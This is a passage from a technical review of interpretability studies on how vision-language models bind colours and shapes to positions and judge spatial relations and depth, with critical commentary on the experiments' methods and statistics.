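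The feature heads drew mostly on the patches of the object the model was about to describe, while the position heads drew mostly on the words for the previous object in the caption. This exposes an ambiguity in the test for position heads. With only two objects, knowing that the right one is taken leads to the same answer as knowing that the left one remains, so the test cannot distinguish heads that choose the next position from heads that pass on the positions already used.

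The model also needs the positions of the objects that the caption already mentions. Patching at the caption's description of the red square, instead of at the last token, revealed heads that match this description to the image and retrieve the square's position. The 2025 version of the paper places these heads mainly in layers 15 to 17. A later version, *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), treats this step as the first of three stages and places it mostly in layers 12 to 16 of Qwen2-VL. Heads in layers 18 and 19 then select the position of the missing object, and heads in layers 20 to 27 retrieve its features.

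### Swapping two positions in the keys

If the feature heads select patches by position, changing a patch's apparent position should make them retrieve the wrong colour. An attention head gives every patch token a key and a value. It compares the keys with a query from the last token, then collects the values of the patches whose keys match best. A patch's key therefore determines whether the head uses that patch, and its value determines what information the head retrieves.

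Assouel and colleagues changed only the keys. Suppose the key of an object at place A is the sum of a position part p_A and a feature part. Averaged over many images with the shapes in random places, the feature parts are the same at A and B, so they cancel in the difference:

D = E[x_B − x_A] = p_B − p_A.

Here x_A and x_B are the average keys of the patches at the two places. The researchers then edited the keys K_A and K_B in a new image:

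K_A′ = K_A + D and K_B′ = K_B − D.

The edit swaps the position parts of the objects at A and B but leaves the values, including the colours, where they were. Each image had four objects with different shapes and colours, and the model had to complete "In this image, the color of the [shape] is" for the shape at A. With the edit in layers 21 to 28 (by the paper's numbering), the model named the colour of the object at B in 93 to 99% of cases, depending on which two positions were swapped.

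This result is the study's best evidence that the feature heads search by position. A head that searched for the shape would still have found the right patches, because the edit left the feature part of the keys unchanged. The same edit was much less effective when applied only to the layers before layer 21 or, more surprisingly, to all layers at once. This may be because earlier layers use the keys for other purposes, so editing them there disrupts more than the final search.

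The language model also has a built-in encoding of each token's position, which it applies by rotating queries and keys. In the 2026 version, the researchers edited the keys before this rotation, and the swap still worked in all six models they tested. However, they added twice the measured difference, so this version shows that a large edit toward another position redirects the model, but not that an edit of the measured size would be enough.

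Position IDs partly encode an object's place relative to the other objects in the image. Assouel and colleagues tested this by putting four objects into one corner of a 3×3 grid, so that the centre cell was the bottom right of a group in the top-left corner but the top left of a group in the bottom-right corner. In the Qwen models, the last token's activations matched the missing object's place within the group better than its place in the whole grid. The difference was smaller in the LLaVA models.

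### Rendered animals and other models

The 2026 version also repeats the intervention on rendered scenes. Using the PUG environment, Assouel and colleagues made 200 images with two animals in different colours. The animals are camels, dolphins and elephants, in green, red or white, on a beach, in a salt desert or in a museum. Their exact positions vary, but one is always clearly further left. After the prompt "There is a red dolphin and a", the researchers changed the output o of the heads that select the position:

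o′ = o + α(d_target − d_original).

The vectors d are average outputs for the left and right animals, and α sets the strength of the change. If the edit works, the model describes the red dolphin again. The researchers made similar edits to the other two groups of heads. All three edits worked in more than 79% of cases in each of seven Qwen and LLaVA models, which ranged from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

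The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be limited to flat shapes on a grid. But with only two animals, a model that had no usable position information and picked one of the two colours at random would give the expected answer half the time, so 79% is less impressive than it would be with nine. The scores also come from the best setting found in a search over α and the number of heads, and the paper doesn't mention checking that setting on separate images. The test distinguishes only left from right, so it provides no evidence about depth, which is the main thing a rendered scene adds to a flat one.

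Assouel and colleagues also tried photographs from COCO. They took the heads' output from when a model was about to name the first object in a numbered list, and inserted it when the model was about to name the second object in another photograph. They expected the model to repeat the first object. This is weaker evidence for position, because the inserted output could mean "first item on the list". Position and list order are hard to separate anyway. When asked to list four shapes in a 2×2 grid, Qwen2-VL-7B went row by row from the top left in every test image.

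The position mechanism also seems to matter for counting. Removing the 250 heads (out of 2,560) that scored highest in the patching tests reduced Qwen2.5-VL-32B's counting accuracy to zero, while removing the 500 lowest-scoring heads left it close to 70%. But low-scoring heads may contribute little to any task, so a fairer comparison would remove heads that matter as much as the high-scoring ones for other questions about images.

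Independent support comes from Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*. They tested five models, including Gemma-3-4b from Google and Pixtral-12B from Mistral. Their main images show three flat squares in a row or column, and the questions ask for the colour of a square next to another one. The researchers patched the last token with activations from a second image, which had other colours and a question about a different place. If the correct answer is the red square on the left of the first image and the black square on the right of the second, there are three possible results:

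- The model still answers "red", so the patch had no effect.
- It answers with the colour of the right square in the first image, so the patch transferred a position.
- It answers "black", so the patch transferred a colour.

In Qwen2-VL-7B, the patch had no effect up to layer 19, transferred the position in layers 20 to 22, and transferred the colour from layer 23 on. The other models showed the same order. Cui and colleagues ran these patching tests only on images that the model had answered correctly, which for Pixtral was 55% of the squares. They examined failures separately, on COCO photographs. Strengthening the position signal in all the image tokens corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4b's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, while changes in random directions corrected 10% and 13%.

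The two groups disagree about where the position is stored. Assouel and colleagues place it in the object's own patches, since editing only the keys of those patches redirects the model. Cui and colleagues exchanged the activations of the patches covering two squares, but the answer didn't reliably change unless they also exchanged the background above and below the squares. The difference may come from the questions, because finding the square next to another one requires more information about the layout than finding a named shape. Nobody has yet run both interventions on the same images and questions.

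How a model links features may also depend on its training. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compares language models with their VLM variants and finds that adding images makes binding more symbolic and less positional. In its training experiments, the binding strategy varied with the visual encoder, and sometimes between runs that differed only in random starting weights. Agreement among the Qwen and LLaVA models therefore does not show that every VLM uses position IDs in the same way.

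### Why shared features cause errors

VLMs make more binding errors when the objects in a scene share colours and shapes, a condition researchers call low feature entropy. Assouel and colleagues used low-entropy 3×3 grids containing all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes, and high-entropy grids in which no two objects shared a colour or shape. Position was harder to read from the model's activations when entropy was low, both at the caption's words and at the last token.

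Assouel and colleagues (2025) didn't know what weakened the position IDs. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests that similar objects compete for attention. The researchers first showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B single coloured shapes and compared its activations for different objects. Activations for objects that shared one feature were moderately similar, as expected if the model represents colour and shape separately. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with this prediction and at 0.63 with the prediction that each combination of colour and shape has its own unrelated vector. When the model then searched for a target among other objects, it attended mainly to those that shared a feature with the target.

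A small calculation shows how this could weaken a position ID. Suppose the model is looking for the red square mentioned in the caption. An object scores one point for being red and one for being square, and the model weights each object by e^(2 × points). In the low-entropy 3×3 grid, four other objects share one feature with the red square and four share none. The red square then gets

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 4e² + 4) ≈ 62%

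of the attention. In the high-entropy grid, none of the other eight shares a feature, and it gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 8) ≈ 87%. The position that the model retrieves is a weighted average over the objects it attends to, so in the low-entropy grid other places contribute 38% of it instead of 13%. The factor of 2 is arbitrary, but any positive factor gives the red square less attention when other objects share its features.

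To test whether weak position IDs cause the errors, Assouel and colleagues replaced them with stronger ones. In the 2025 version, they took the last token's activation at layer 18 and replaced it with an average from high-entropy images in which the missing object was in the same place. In the 2026 version, they replaced the output of the heads that select the position and used four other models:

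| Model | High entropy | Low entropy | Low entropy, repaired | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 3×3 grid | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 4×4 grid | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 55% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.703 | 0.275 | 0.321 | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.750 | 0.412 | 0.516 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.912 | 0.690 | 0.801 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.899 | 0.512 | 0.623 | 29% |

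The repair helped every model, so poor position information causes some of the errors. But it closed only about half of the gap between high- and low-entropy images in Qwen2-VL-7B, and less than a third in three of the four models tested later. Assouel and colleagues suggest that it helped LLaVA-1.5-7B so little because that model's position IDs are imprecise even in high-entropy images.

A gap remains after the repair even though the researchers choose the replacement according to where the missing object really is, so the model no longer has to find that place itself. If the model still names the wrong object, the feature heads may be collecting features from several similar objects. Alternatively, at least in the 2025 experiment, the repair may have come too early. It changed layer 18, but some position heads are in layers 19 to 21 and could have added the weaker signal again. Repeating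 the patch at each of these layers would show which explanation is right.

### Copying a neighbour's colour

Objects of the same kind share most of their features, so position should be especially important for telling them apart. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, tested this on 524 images of three to six objects of one class, such as cars, people or bottles. Nearly all the images are photographs from existing datasets and the web. The 9,580 questions link colours to positions, like the questions about cars in the first section. They count a wrong answer as misbinding if it would have been right for another object in the group. For example, if the leftmost car is red and the others are white and blue, answering "white" for the leftmost car is misbinding, but answering "green" is not.

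| Model | Correct | Misbinding | Share of misbindings from an adjacent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 78.7% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2% | 19.0% | 80.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3% | 18.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% | 82.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7% | 14.0% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 84.6% |

Misbinding accounts for more than half of the errors in every model except Gemini-3.5-Flash, where it accounts for 29%. The models therefore often recognise a colour in the picture but assign it to the wrong object, though much less often than LLaVA-1.5, the oldest model in the comparison.

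About 80% of the copied answers come from an adjacent object, which Xu and colleagues see as evidence of competition between neighbours. But most of the groups are so small that a model would often pick a neighbour by chance. In a row of n objects, a wrong object chosen at random is adjacent to the right one with an average probability of 2/n. This is 67% for three objects, 33% for six, and about 60% for the benchmark's mix of group sizes. Some questions also favour neighbours. If a model answers "red" when asked for the colour of the car to the right of the red car, it is counted as copying from an adjacent object, even if it only repeated a word from the question. The preference for neighbours is probably real, but much smaller than the 80% figure suggests.

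This preference fits the account of position IDs, because a slightly inaccurate position would lead a model to the object next to the right one. But Xu and colleagues examined only the models' answers, and a model that bound features correctly but misjudged which car was second from the left would make the same errors. They also measured distance by the order of the objects, not in pixels, so their results can't show whether two cars are easier to confuse when they are closer together.

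## Spatial relations between objects

A VLM that assigns the leftmost car the colour of the car next to it may only have misjudged which car is leftmost. Researchers check this by testing positions without asking about colours. Their tests must separate questions that sound alike but require different information.

### Place, relation and viewpoint

Suppose a toy car stands in the left half of a picture, facing the camera. A ball lies on a stool to the right of the car, also in the left half. The ball is nearer to the camera than the car, and the stool makes it appear higher in the picture.

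| Question | Answer | What determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which half of the picture is the ball in? | left | the ball's place in the picture |
| From the camera, is the ball left or right of the car? | right | the places of both objects |
| From the driver's seat, which side is the ball on? | left | the direction the car faces |
| Which is nearer to the camera? | the ball | the depth of both objects |

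Moving both objects into the right half of the picture changes only the first answer. Turning the car around on the spot changes only the third. Moving the camera to the opposite side of the scene reverses the second and fourth answers but doesn't change the third.

The second and third questions use different frames of reference, or standpoints for judging directions. "The ball is to the left of the car" is false from the camera's viewpoint but true from the driver's seat. People use both frames, so a model's answer may count as wrong only because the tester had the other frame in mind. CLEVR avoids this problem because its relations all follow the camera's direction and its cubes, spheres and cylinders have no front.

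Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the COMFORT benchmark to test how VLMs handle this ambiguity. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, cite it as evidence that models frequently fail to use frames of reference consistently. Inconsistency is a bigger problem than an unusual choice of frame. A tester could notice and allow for a model always judging from the driver's seat, but a model that switches frames between questions can give contradictory answers about a single scene.

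### Position scores on PUG:SPAR

PUG:SPAR tests the simplest case, an animal's place in the picture. Given an image of one animal, a contrastive model chooses between captions that place it on the left or on the right. The ten models tested in *PUG* scored about 47 to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They scored about 50 to 67% when the choice was between bottom and top, and about 51 to 60% on images with two animals.

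The left-right test should have 640 images (10 backgrounds × 32 animals × 2 sides), which gives a sampling error of about two percentage points. No model is therefore clearly better than guessing on left and right, but the best score on bottom and top is well above chance.

The one-animal test rules out a bag-of-words representation, the usual explanation for failures with swapped colours. One caption contains "left" and the other "right", so a model that merely listed "elephant" and "left" among the contents of the image would always choose correctly. Poor recognition of the animal can't explain the result either, because both captions name the same animal. The match score evidently doesn't connect the words "left" and "right" to the sides of the picture, although the image vector may still contain the animal's position.

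One possible reason is that web captions provide little training in left and right. A mirrored photograph usually still fits its caption, so a model can match the two without distinguishing left from right. Fine-tuning on PUG:AR4T, a set of rendered scenes, is an attempt to provide examples that require this distinction.

Many generative VLMs do much better. Cui and colleagues tested several on COCO-spatial, a set of photographs with questions such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a newspaper. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the two options, and gave credit only if both answers were correct, so guessing scores 25%. Gemma-3-4b scored 53% and Qwen2-VL-2B 60%, but Qwen2-VL-7B reached 96% and Qwen3-VL-8B 99%.

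### Swapping activations between mirrored images

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find out how vision-language models judge left and right. They gave a model a photograph from COCO-spatial and a question such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", then replaced some of its activations at one layer with those it produced for the photograph's mirror image, for which the correct answer is reversed. They measured how far this moved the model's answer towards the correct answer for the mirror image.

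If P is the model's probability for the answer that is correct for the original photograph, the shift is

(P_original − P_swapped) / (P_original − P_mirrored).

For example, if P is 0.9 for the original, 0.1 for the mirrored photograph and 0.3 after the swap, the shift is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A shift of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means the model answers as if it had received the mirrored photograph.

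The researchers swapped either all the image patches, all the text tokens or only the words for the two objects. Swapping the image patches had a strong effect only in early layers, while swapping the text tokens worked from the middle layers on. Swapping only the object words worked in a narrow band of middle layers. Information about each object's position therefore seems to move from the image patches to the word for that object, and then to the rest of the text.

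As a control, Kang and colleagues changed the colours of the photograph instead of mirroring it. The measured shifts were mostly noise, ranging from about −20 to 20. This control is hard to interpret because changing the colours should hardly affect an answer about left and right. The denominator is therefore close to zero, and any small fluctuation produces a large number.

They also used the swap to study colours, with 100 pairs of images in which two objects stayed in the same places but exchanged colours. Swapping the colour words' activations in middle layers changed the answer much more than swapping those of other words. In one example, swapping the activations of "backpack" had no effect, as expected if the word encodes only the object's location, which was the same in both images. The researchers suggest that a colour word also receives the location of its colour, and that the model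 matches it to the object word with the same location. This would bind attributes through position, much like the position IDs that Assouel and colleagues found, but in the words of the question.

### Extracting spatial IDs

Kang and colleagues use the term "spatial ID" for the part of an object word's activation that encodes the object's location. To isolate spatial IDs, they pasted pairs of rendered objects, drawn from a set of 55 from Objaverse, into the cells of a 4×4 grid on photographic backgrounds. They used 90 pairs of objects, four sizes and 16 × 15 arrangements, for a total of 86,400 images. The objects are 3D renderings, but the scenes are flat collages without a shared ground plane or consistent perspective.

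Let φ(o; i, j) be the activation of the word for object o when the object is in cell (i, j). The first step is to average over all 16 cells:

φ̄(o) = (1/16) Σ φ(o; i, j).

This average contains what the word's activations have in common wherever the object is, such as the meaning of "mug". Subtracting it leaves the part that depends on the cell:

Δ(o; i, j) = φ(o; i, j) − φ̄(o).

Averaging over N objects then removes most of what is peculiar to each one:

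Δ(i, j) = (1/N) Σ Δ(o; i, j).

This is the spatial ID of the cell. To get a horizontal direction, the researchers took every pair of cells in the same row, subtracted one ID from the other, always in the same order, and averaged the 24 differences. They found the vertical direction the same way from the columns.

Plotted along these two directions, the 16 IDs formed an approximate 4×4 grid in the layers where image and text information come together. The words "left" and "right" each lay nearer to the IDs of cells on their own side. The IDs were similar when the question didn't mention direction ("Is there an x or y in the image?"). In some models, however, the horizontal and vertical directions were highly correlated, so those models may partly confuse the two.

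Kang and colleagues also give a simplified account of how such IDs could arise. Suppose each image patch p has the activation

x_p = s_p + Pψ(p),

where s_p describes its content, ψ(p) encodes its position and P is a matrix. If an object's word attends almost entirely to the patch showing that object, it receives a linear transformation of that patch's activation. Averaging over the cells and subtracting cancels the content, which is the same in every cell, and leaves

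Δ(i, j) ≈ M(ψ(i, j) − ψ̄),

where M is a fixed matrix and ψ̄ is the average position code. Simple linear readouts of this vector could then favour "left" or "right".

In three models, a linear map of rank 3 from the position codes to the spatial IDs accounted for 85 to 90% of the variation in the IDs. The researchers measured this on the same positions they had used to fit the map, so the figure may be too high. They also acknowledge that real models have more noise and nonlinearity than the derivation allows for.

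### Steering the answer with spatial IDs

If models use spatial IDs, changing the ID in an object's word should change the answer. Kang and colleagues tested this on COCO-spatial photographs by adding the ID of one cell to the word's activation x and subtracting the ID of its mirror image:

x′ = x + Δ(i, j) − Δ(mirrored cell).

An answer counted as flipped if the two options' probabilities switched order. Across 11 models, the spatial IDs flipped a median of about 64% of answers, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length.

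The IDs came from collages of rendered objects but worked on ordinary photographs, so they encode more than the peculiarities of the collages. However, the edits were very large, because the researchers scaled each ID to five times the length of the word's activation. They also subtracted the opposing ID, which they argue keeps the result from growing too much. But if the IDs of opposite cells point in roughly opposite directions, as the grid suggests, the subtraction makes the edit longer, up to ten times the length of the original activation. The size of the edits may explain why even random vectors flipped almost a third of the answers. The researchers also selected the layers where the spatial IDs had the strongest effect and used the same layers for the noise, which favours the IDs in the comparison.

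A further test shows that the location of the edit matters. The researchers extracted IDs either from the object words or from the words "left" and "right" in the question, and applied them to either kind of word. These are the percentages of answers they flipped:

| Model | Object IDs on object words | Object IDs on direction words | Direction-word IDs on object words | Direction-word IDs on direction words |
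|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 81.2 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 18.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 72.4 | 48.0 | 38.8 | 6.1 |
| LLaVA 7B | 46.3 | 26.2 | 30.5 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA 13B | 48.3 | 15.3 | 19.4 | 8.2 |

The effect is strongest when both the IDs and the edits involve object words. But object IDs applied to the direction words still flip nearly half of the Qwen models' answers, so the information isn't confined to the object words.

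The IDs also affected other relations. Moving an object's ID away from its neighbour's made "far" more likely and "near" less likely, and moving it between those of two other objects made "between" more likely. In LLaVA, horizontal changes didn't affect answers about above and below, and vertical changes didn't affect answers about left and right. A similar procedure on short videos produced IDs for time, which shifted answers towards "before" or "after".

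### Diagnosing errors in LLaVA and Llama

Spatial IDs can also help determine whether a model made an error because it failed to detect an object, failed to transfer the object's location to the right word, or drew the wrong conclusion from correct locations. Kang and colleagues examined LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, which made the most errors on COCO-spatial.

They first projected each object word onto the horizontal and vertical directions to find the position it encoded. If the dog is left of the cat in the photograph but its word encodes a position to the right of the cat's, a model that uses these positions correctly will still answer incorrectly. In both models, wrong answers tended to occur when the encoded positions were wrong, so many errors seem to arise before the language model compares the objects.

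In the second test, the researchers blurred either the object in the photograph or one of four regions elsewhere, and measured which changed the answer more. LLaVA's answers depended relatively more on regions away from the object when they were wrong than when they were right. The researchers conclude that its vision encoder probably detected the object poorly. Llama showed no such difference, so they attribute its errors to the transfer of information from image patches to words.

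In a follow-up on the collages, inserting the correct spatial IDs directly at LLaVA's first layer raised accuracy by 13.4% over the baseline, while inserting them in later layers had little effect. In Llama, inserting them in early layers had little effect, and inserting them in middle layers raised accuracy by about 1%.

The diagnosis is better supported for LLaVA, because the blurring and insertion results are consistent. For Llama, it depends mainly on a very small improvement and on the lack of a difference in the blurring test, which could also mean that the test wasn't sensitive enough. The researchers call their conclusions preliminary and don't claim that all of a model's errors come from one component.

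Models whose answers were easier to change with spatial IDs also tended to be more accurate. Kang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen2-2B on collages with an additional loss that rewarded producing the correct spatial IDs. After 3,200 steps, its accuracy on COCO-spatial had risen from 77% to 91%, compared with 85% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data.

### Two sources of positional information

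Kang and colleagues assume in their derivation that information about position reaches the words from the image patches, but a language model might also compute the arrangement itself. Cui and colleagues find evidence for both. The vision encoder's output already encodes the objects' positions and order, and the language model builds its own representation of their order in the tokens for the patches that show them.

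The researchers also used drawn shapes and pictures of objects, arranged in rows and columns like the flat squares in the previous section, but no rendered 3D scenes. They trained linear probes on the encoder's output for the object patches to predict whether an object was first, second or third. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on new images. When applied to the background, they also labelled the patches directly above and below the left-hand square "left", so the labels formed vertical strips.

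In Gemma-3-4b, these strips come from the position vector that the encoder adds to every patch at the start, which gives patches in the same column something in common before any further processing. Qwen2-VL-7B has no such vectors and encodes position only when patches exchange information. In that model, the probe performs at chance at the start, and the strips develop over the first five to ten layers.

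To test whether the language model uses the strips, Cui and colleagues exchanged the left and right strips with those from a second image, chosen so that the colours stayed in place and only the information about order changed. In Qwen2-VL-7B, this switched the answer to the square on the opposite side, whether they made the exchange at the encoder's output or in the language model up to about layer 24. As the previous section noted, exchanging only the squares' own patches didn't do this reliably.

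The researchers then removed the encoder's information about order. They replaced each square's patches with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the middle, and replaced the background with that of an empty image. The table gives the accuracy before and after this change:

| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.00 → 0.60 | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
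| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.51 | 0.96 → 0.19 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 0.98 → 0.57 | 0.99 → 0.64 | 0.99 → 0.54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.63 → 0.42 |

Cui and colleagues compare these results with a chance level of 0.33 and conclude that the language model partly makes up for the loss. But each question gives the middle object's colour, as in "The color of the square to the left of the green square is", so a model that rules out that colour and guesses between the other two is right half the time. Compared with 0.50, the remaining accuracy of the Qwen and Gemma models is mostly little or no better than guessing.

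The evidence for the second mechanism is better. After removing the encoder's information, the researchers exchanged only the object patches at different layers of the language model. In Qwen2-VL-7B, this changed the answer in layers 11 to 20, so by then these patches must have acquired some information about order. The encoder is clearly the more important source in the Qwen and Gemma models. Pixtral seems to be an exception. Exchanging strips affects its answers only in layers 8 to 17, where its language model also builds its own representation, and removing the encoder's information doesn't consistently reduce its accuracy.

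Another experiment separates an object's place in the picture from its relation to other objects. It uses two rows of three squares, one further left than the other, with the last square of the left row in the same place as the first square of the right row. A probe trained on both rows correctly labeled this shared place "right" in the left row and "left" in the right row, which it could not have done from absolute position alone. But a probe trained on only one row did poorly on the other, so the encoder's output also contains absolute position. The language model's own representation mostly encodes relative position.

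These findings are compatible with the account of spatial IDs. Kang and colleagues describe how the word for an object carries the object's location, while Cui and colleagues ask where this information originates. The spatial-ID derivation itself starts from position codes in the image patches. The two studies differ on how long the image patches matter, but they also give the model different kinds of questions. "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" names both objects, so the words for them can store their locations. "The color of the square to the left of the green square is" doesn't name the square that the model has to find, so the model needs the image again to get its colour.

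The derivation assumes that a word gets its object's location from the patch showing the object, but the strip experiments suggest that those patches alone are often not enough. Kang and colleagues swapped all the image patches at once, so their results don't settle this. Researchers could test it by swapping only the object patches, and then whole strips, while asking questions that name both objects.

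The corrections on photographs are also hard to interpret. Besides the improvements on COCO-spatial, Cui and colleagues corrected 76% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors on "in front of" and "behind" in another set of photographs, compared with 27% for random directions. As described in the paper, the method adds the same vectors to every image token, which doesn't increase the difference between the tokens of two objects, so it isn't obvious why it helps. A direction learned from left and right also corrected a third of the errors on above and below, almost as many as a direction learned from vertical arrangements. Cui and colleagues suggest that the two axes share a general code for "first" and "second".

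### Height and distance

Spatial IDs form a flat grid, so they have no obvious way to encode depth. When Kang and colleagues changed only the height encoded in LLaVA-1.5-7B's spatial IDs, the model's answers about depth also changed. IDs that made "above" more likely also made "front" more likely and "behind" less likely.

Perspective gives models a reason to connect height and distance, though in the opposite direction. For a level camera at height H above flat ground, an object on the ground at distance Z appears below the horizon by

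y = fH/Z,

where f is the focal length. With the camera 1.5 metres up, an object 3 metres away appears 0.5f below the horizon, and one 6 metres away only 0.25f. The further object is therefore higher in the picture. The rule fails for objects that don't rest on the ground, such as the ball on the stool.

Min and colleagues tested whether VLMs use a shortcut for judging depth, treating the object that is higher in the picture as further away. They call an example consistent if the further object is higher, and counter if it is lower. In EmbSpatial-Bench, a set of questions about indoor scenes, 80.9% of the depth questions are consistent and 10.7% are counter. In the rest, the two objects are at nearly the same height. Always choosing the higher object as the further one would therefore be correct for 88% of the questions with a clear difference in height.

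All the tested models did worse on counter examples. But counter examples in such images may be harder for other reasons, such as objects that are small or partly hidden. To control for this, the researchers built SpatialTunnel in Blender. Each scene shows a corridor with a square cross-section and two objects on its floor, walls or ceiling. A more distant object appears nearer the centre of the picture, so it appears higher if it is on the floor and lower if it is on the ceiling. The researchers kept the two distances fixed and moved each object through 16 positions around the corridor, giving 256 combinations. They then asked the models which object was closer or further.

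In the table, the EmbSpatial-Bench columns give accuracy in percent. The SpatialTunnel columns give the average probability, also in percent, that the model assigned to the correct answer, "yes" or "no".

| Model | EmbSpatial-Bench, consistent | EmbSpatial-Bench, counter | SpatialTunnel, consistent | SpatialTunnel, counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 63.5 | 34.9 | 56.5 | 48.7 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0 | 27.1 | 50.4 | 47.1 |
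| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 | 32.6 | 77.6 | 36.0 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0 | 59.7 | 81.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3 | 41.7 | 94.8 | 88.0 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B uses height as a cue for distance, since its score in the tunnel falls by more than 40 points when the cue is misleading. That drop is small for Molmo and NVILA, but only because they are close to guessing. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the drop is almost 32 points on EmbSpatial-Bench but only about 7 in the tunnel, so much of its trouble with the counter examples in EmbSpatial-Bench probably has causes other than the height cue.

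Additional spatial training doesn't reliably remove the shortcut. Min and colleagues fine-tuned Molmo-7B, NVILA-Lite-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B on up to two million examples from existing datasets. NVILA's scores rose to 87.5 on consistent tunnel scenes and 74.9 on counter ones, but the gap between them grew from about 3 to 13 points. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on counter scenes stayed at about 35. RoboRefer, which has the same base model as NVILA, did better after training on more than 20 million examples, some of which included depth maps. It's unclear how much of RoboRefer's advantage comes from the amount of data and how much from the depth maps.

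To look for the shortcut inside the models, the researchers asked two questions about each image with the objects in opposite order, such as "Is A above or below B?" and "Is B above or below A?". They subtracted the last token's activation for the first question from that for the second. Averaging these differences gives a direction for each relation. Their entanglement index compares the directions by cosine similarity:

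¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)].

The index is zero if height and distance are independent, and positive if "above" is associated with "far". It was positive for every model with a reported value. In the NVILA family, RoboRefer had the lowest value, at 0.36, compared with 0.54 to 0.61 for the others.

The index alone doesn't predict a model's behaviour. The original Molmo-7B has a lower value (0.28) than RoboRefer but is far less accurate on counter examples. Min and colleagues calculated the index on EmbSpatial-Bench, where the further object is usually higher. If a model represents the height difference even when the question is about distance, the index will be positive even if the model doesn't use height to answer. Calculating it on SpatialTunnel, where height and distance vary independently, would avoid this problem. A second measure, how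 consistent the "far" direction is across images, has better support. When they calculated it on SpatialTunnel, it correlated with accuracy on counter examples in both EmbSpatial-Bench and another benchmark (0.76 and 0.80).

Nobody has explained why LLaVA connects "above" with "front" while these models connect it with "far". Kang and colleagues also describe inconsistently how the corresponding words line up inside LLaVA, placing "above" near "behind" in one passage and near "front" in another. Because the studies used different models and wording, a useful test would be to steer LLaVA on SpatialTunnel scenes using both "in front of" and "closer to the camera".

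### Shuffling colours and positions in SynSpat3D

Distances between objects, unlike their distances to the camera, stay the same from every viewpoint. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (Wang and Gao, 2026) introduces SynSpat3D, a rendered dataset for testing whether VLMs represent this viewpoint-independent layout. Its scenes contain cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours on a plain floor, and a model receives 16 frames from a moving camera.

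In one experiment, they rendered 50 scenes in three versions: the original, one with the colours shuffled among the objects, and one with the positions shuffled. They put the same questions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B for each version and counted how often its answer changed:

| Question | Colours shuffled | Positions shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer to a third? | 41.0% | 48.6% |
| Is one object left of, right of, in front of or behind another? | 3.5% | 7.3% |

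Wang and Gao argue that shuffling the colours shouldn't change any answers, because the objects stay where they are. They conclude that the model relies on colour instead of a stable map of the scene. But the questions identify objects by colour, as in "Which is closer to the magenta cube: the purple sphere or the cyan cube?" If the model gets the same question after the colours change, "the magenta cube" may refer to a different cube, or to nothing. Even a model that located the named objects perfectly would then often have to change its answer. If the named objects effectively end up in random places, the correct answer changes about half the time, so a change rate of 41% isn't evidence of an error.

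The low numbers in the second row are more worrying. Shuffling the positions should reverse the correct answer to many questions about left and right, but the model changed its answer only 7.3% of the time. The frame of reference may add to the difficulty. The dataset defines left and right by the first frame, but an object that starts on the left of another can end up on its right as the camera moves.

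A better test would change the question together with the colours. If the magenta cube becomes yellow, the question should ask about the yellow cube. The correct answer then stays the same, and any change in the model's answer is an error caused by colour.

Wang and Gao also used probes to find out what the model's activations contain. At layer 17 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a simple classifier identified shape perfectly and colour about half the time, where chance is one in eight. A linear probe for the objects' x-coordinate did worse than always predicting the average. A probe for the z-coordinate accounted for 28% of the variation. The researchers attribute this to depth cues, but the probe may have detected size instead, because the dataset's description defines z as height above the floor, and every object rests on the floor with its z-coordinate set by its size.

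The researchers isolated position by averaging each object's activations over many scenes, much as Kang and colleagues averaged over cells, and removing the directions that described the object's identity. In the middle layers, the remaining activations resembled the layout of the scene more closely. Adding a vector along the x-direction to an object's activations then moved the probe's estimate of x the expected way in 54 of 60 trials, compared with 29 of 60 for a control vector. This is weak evidence that the model uses the direction, because the researchers constructed the vector to change the probe's output, chose a control that the probe cannot detect, and measured the probe's estimate rather than the model's answers.

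Their training experiment provides more direct evidence that the layout matters. While fine-tuning two models on SynSpat3D, Wang and Gao added a penalty on the objects' activations h, after removing the identity directions:

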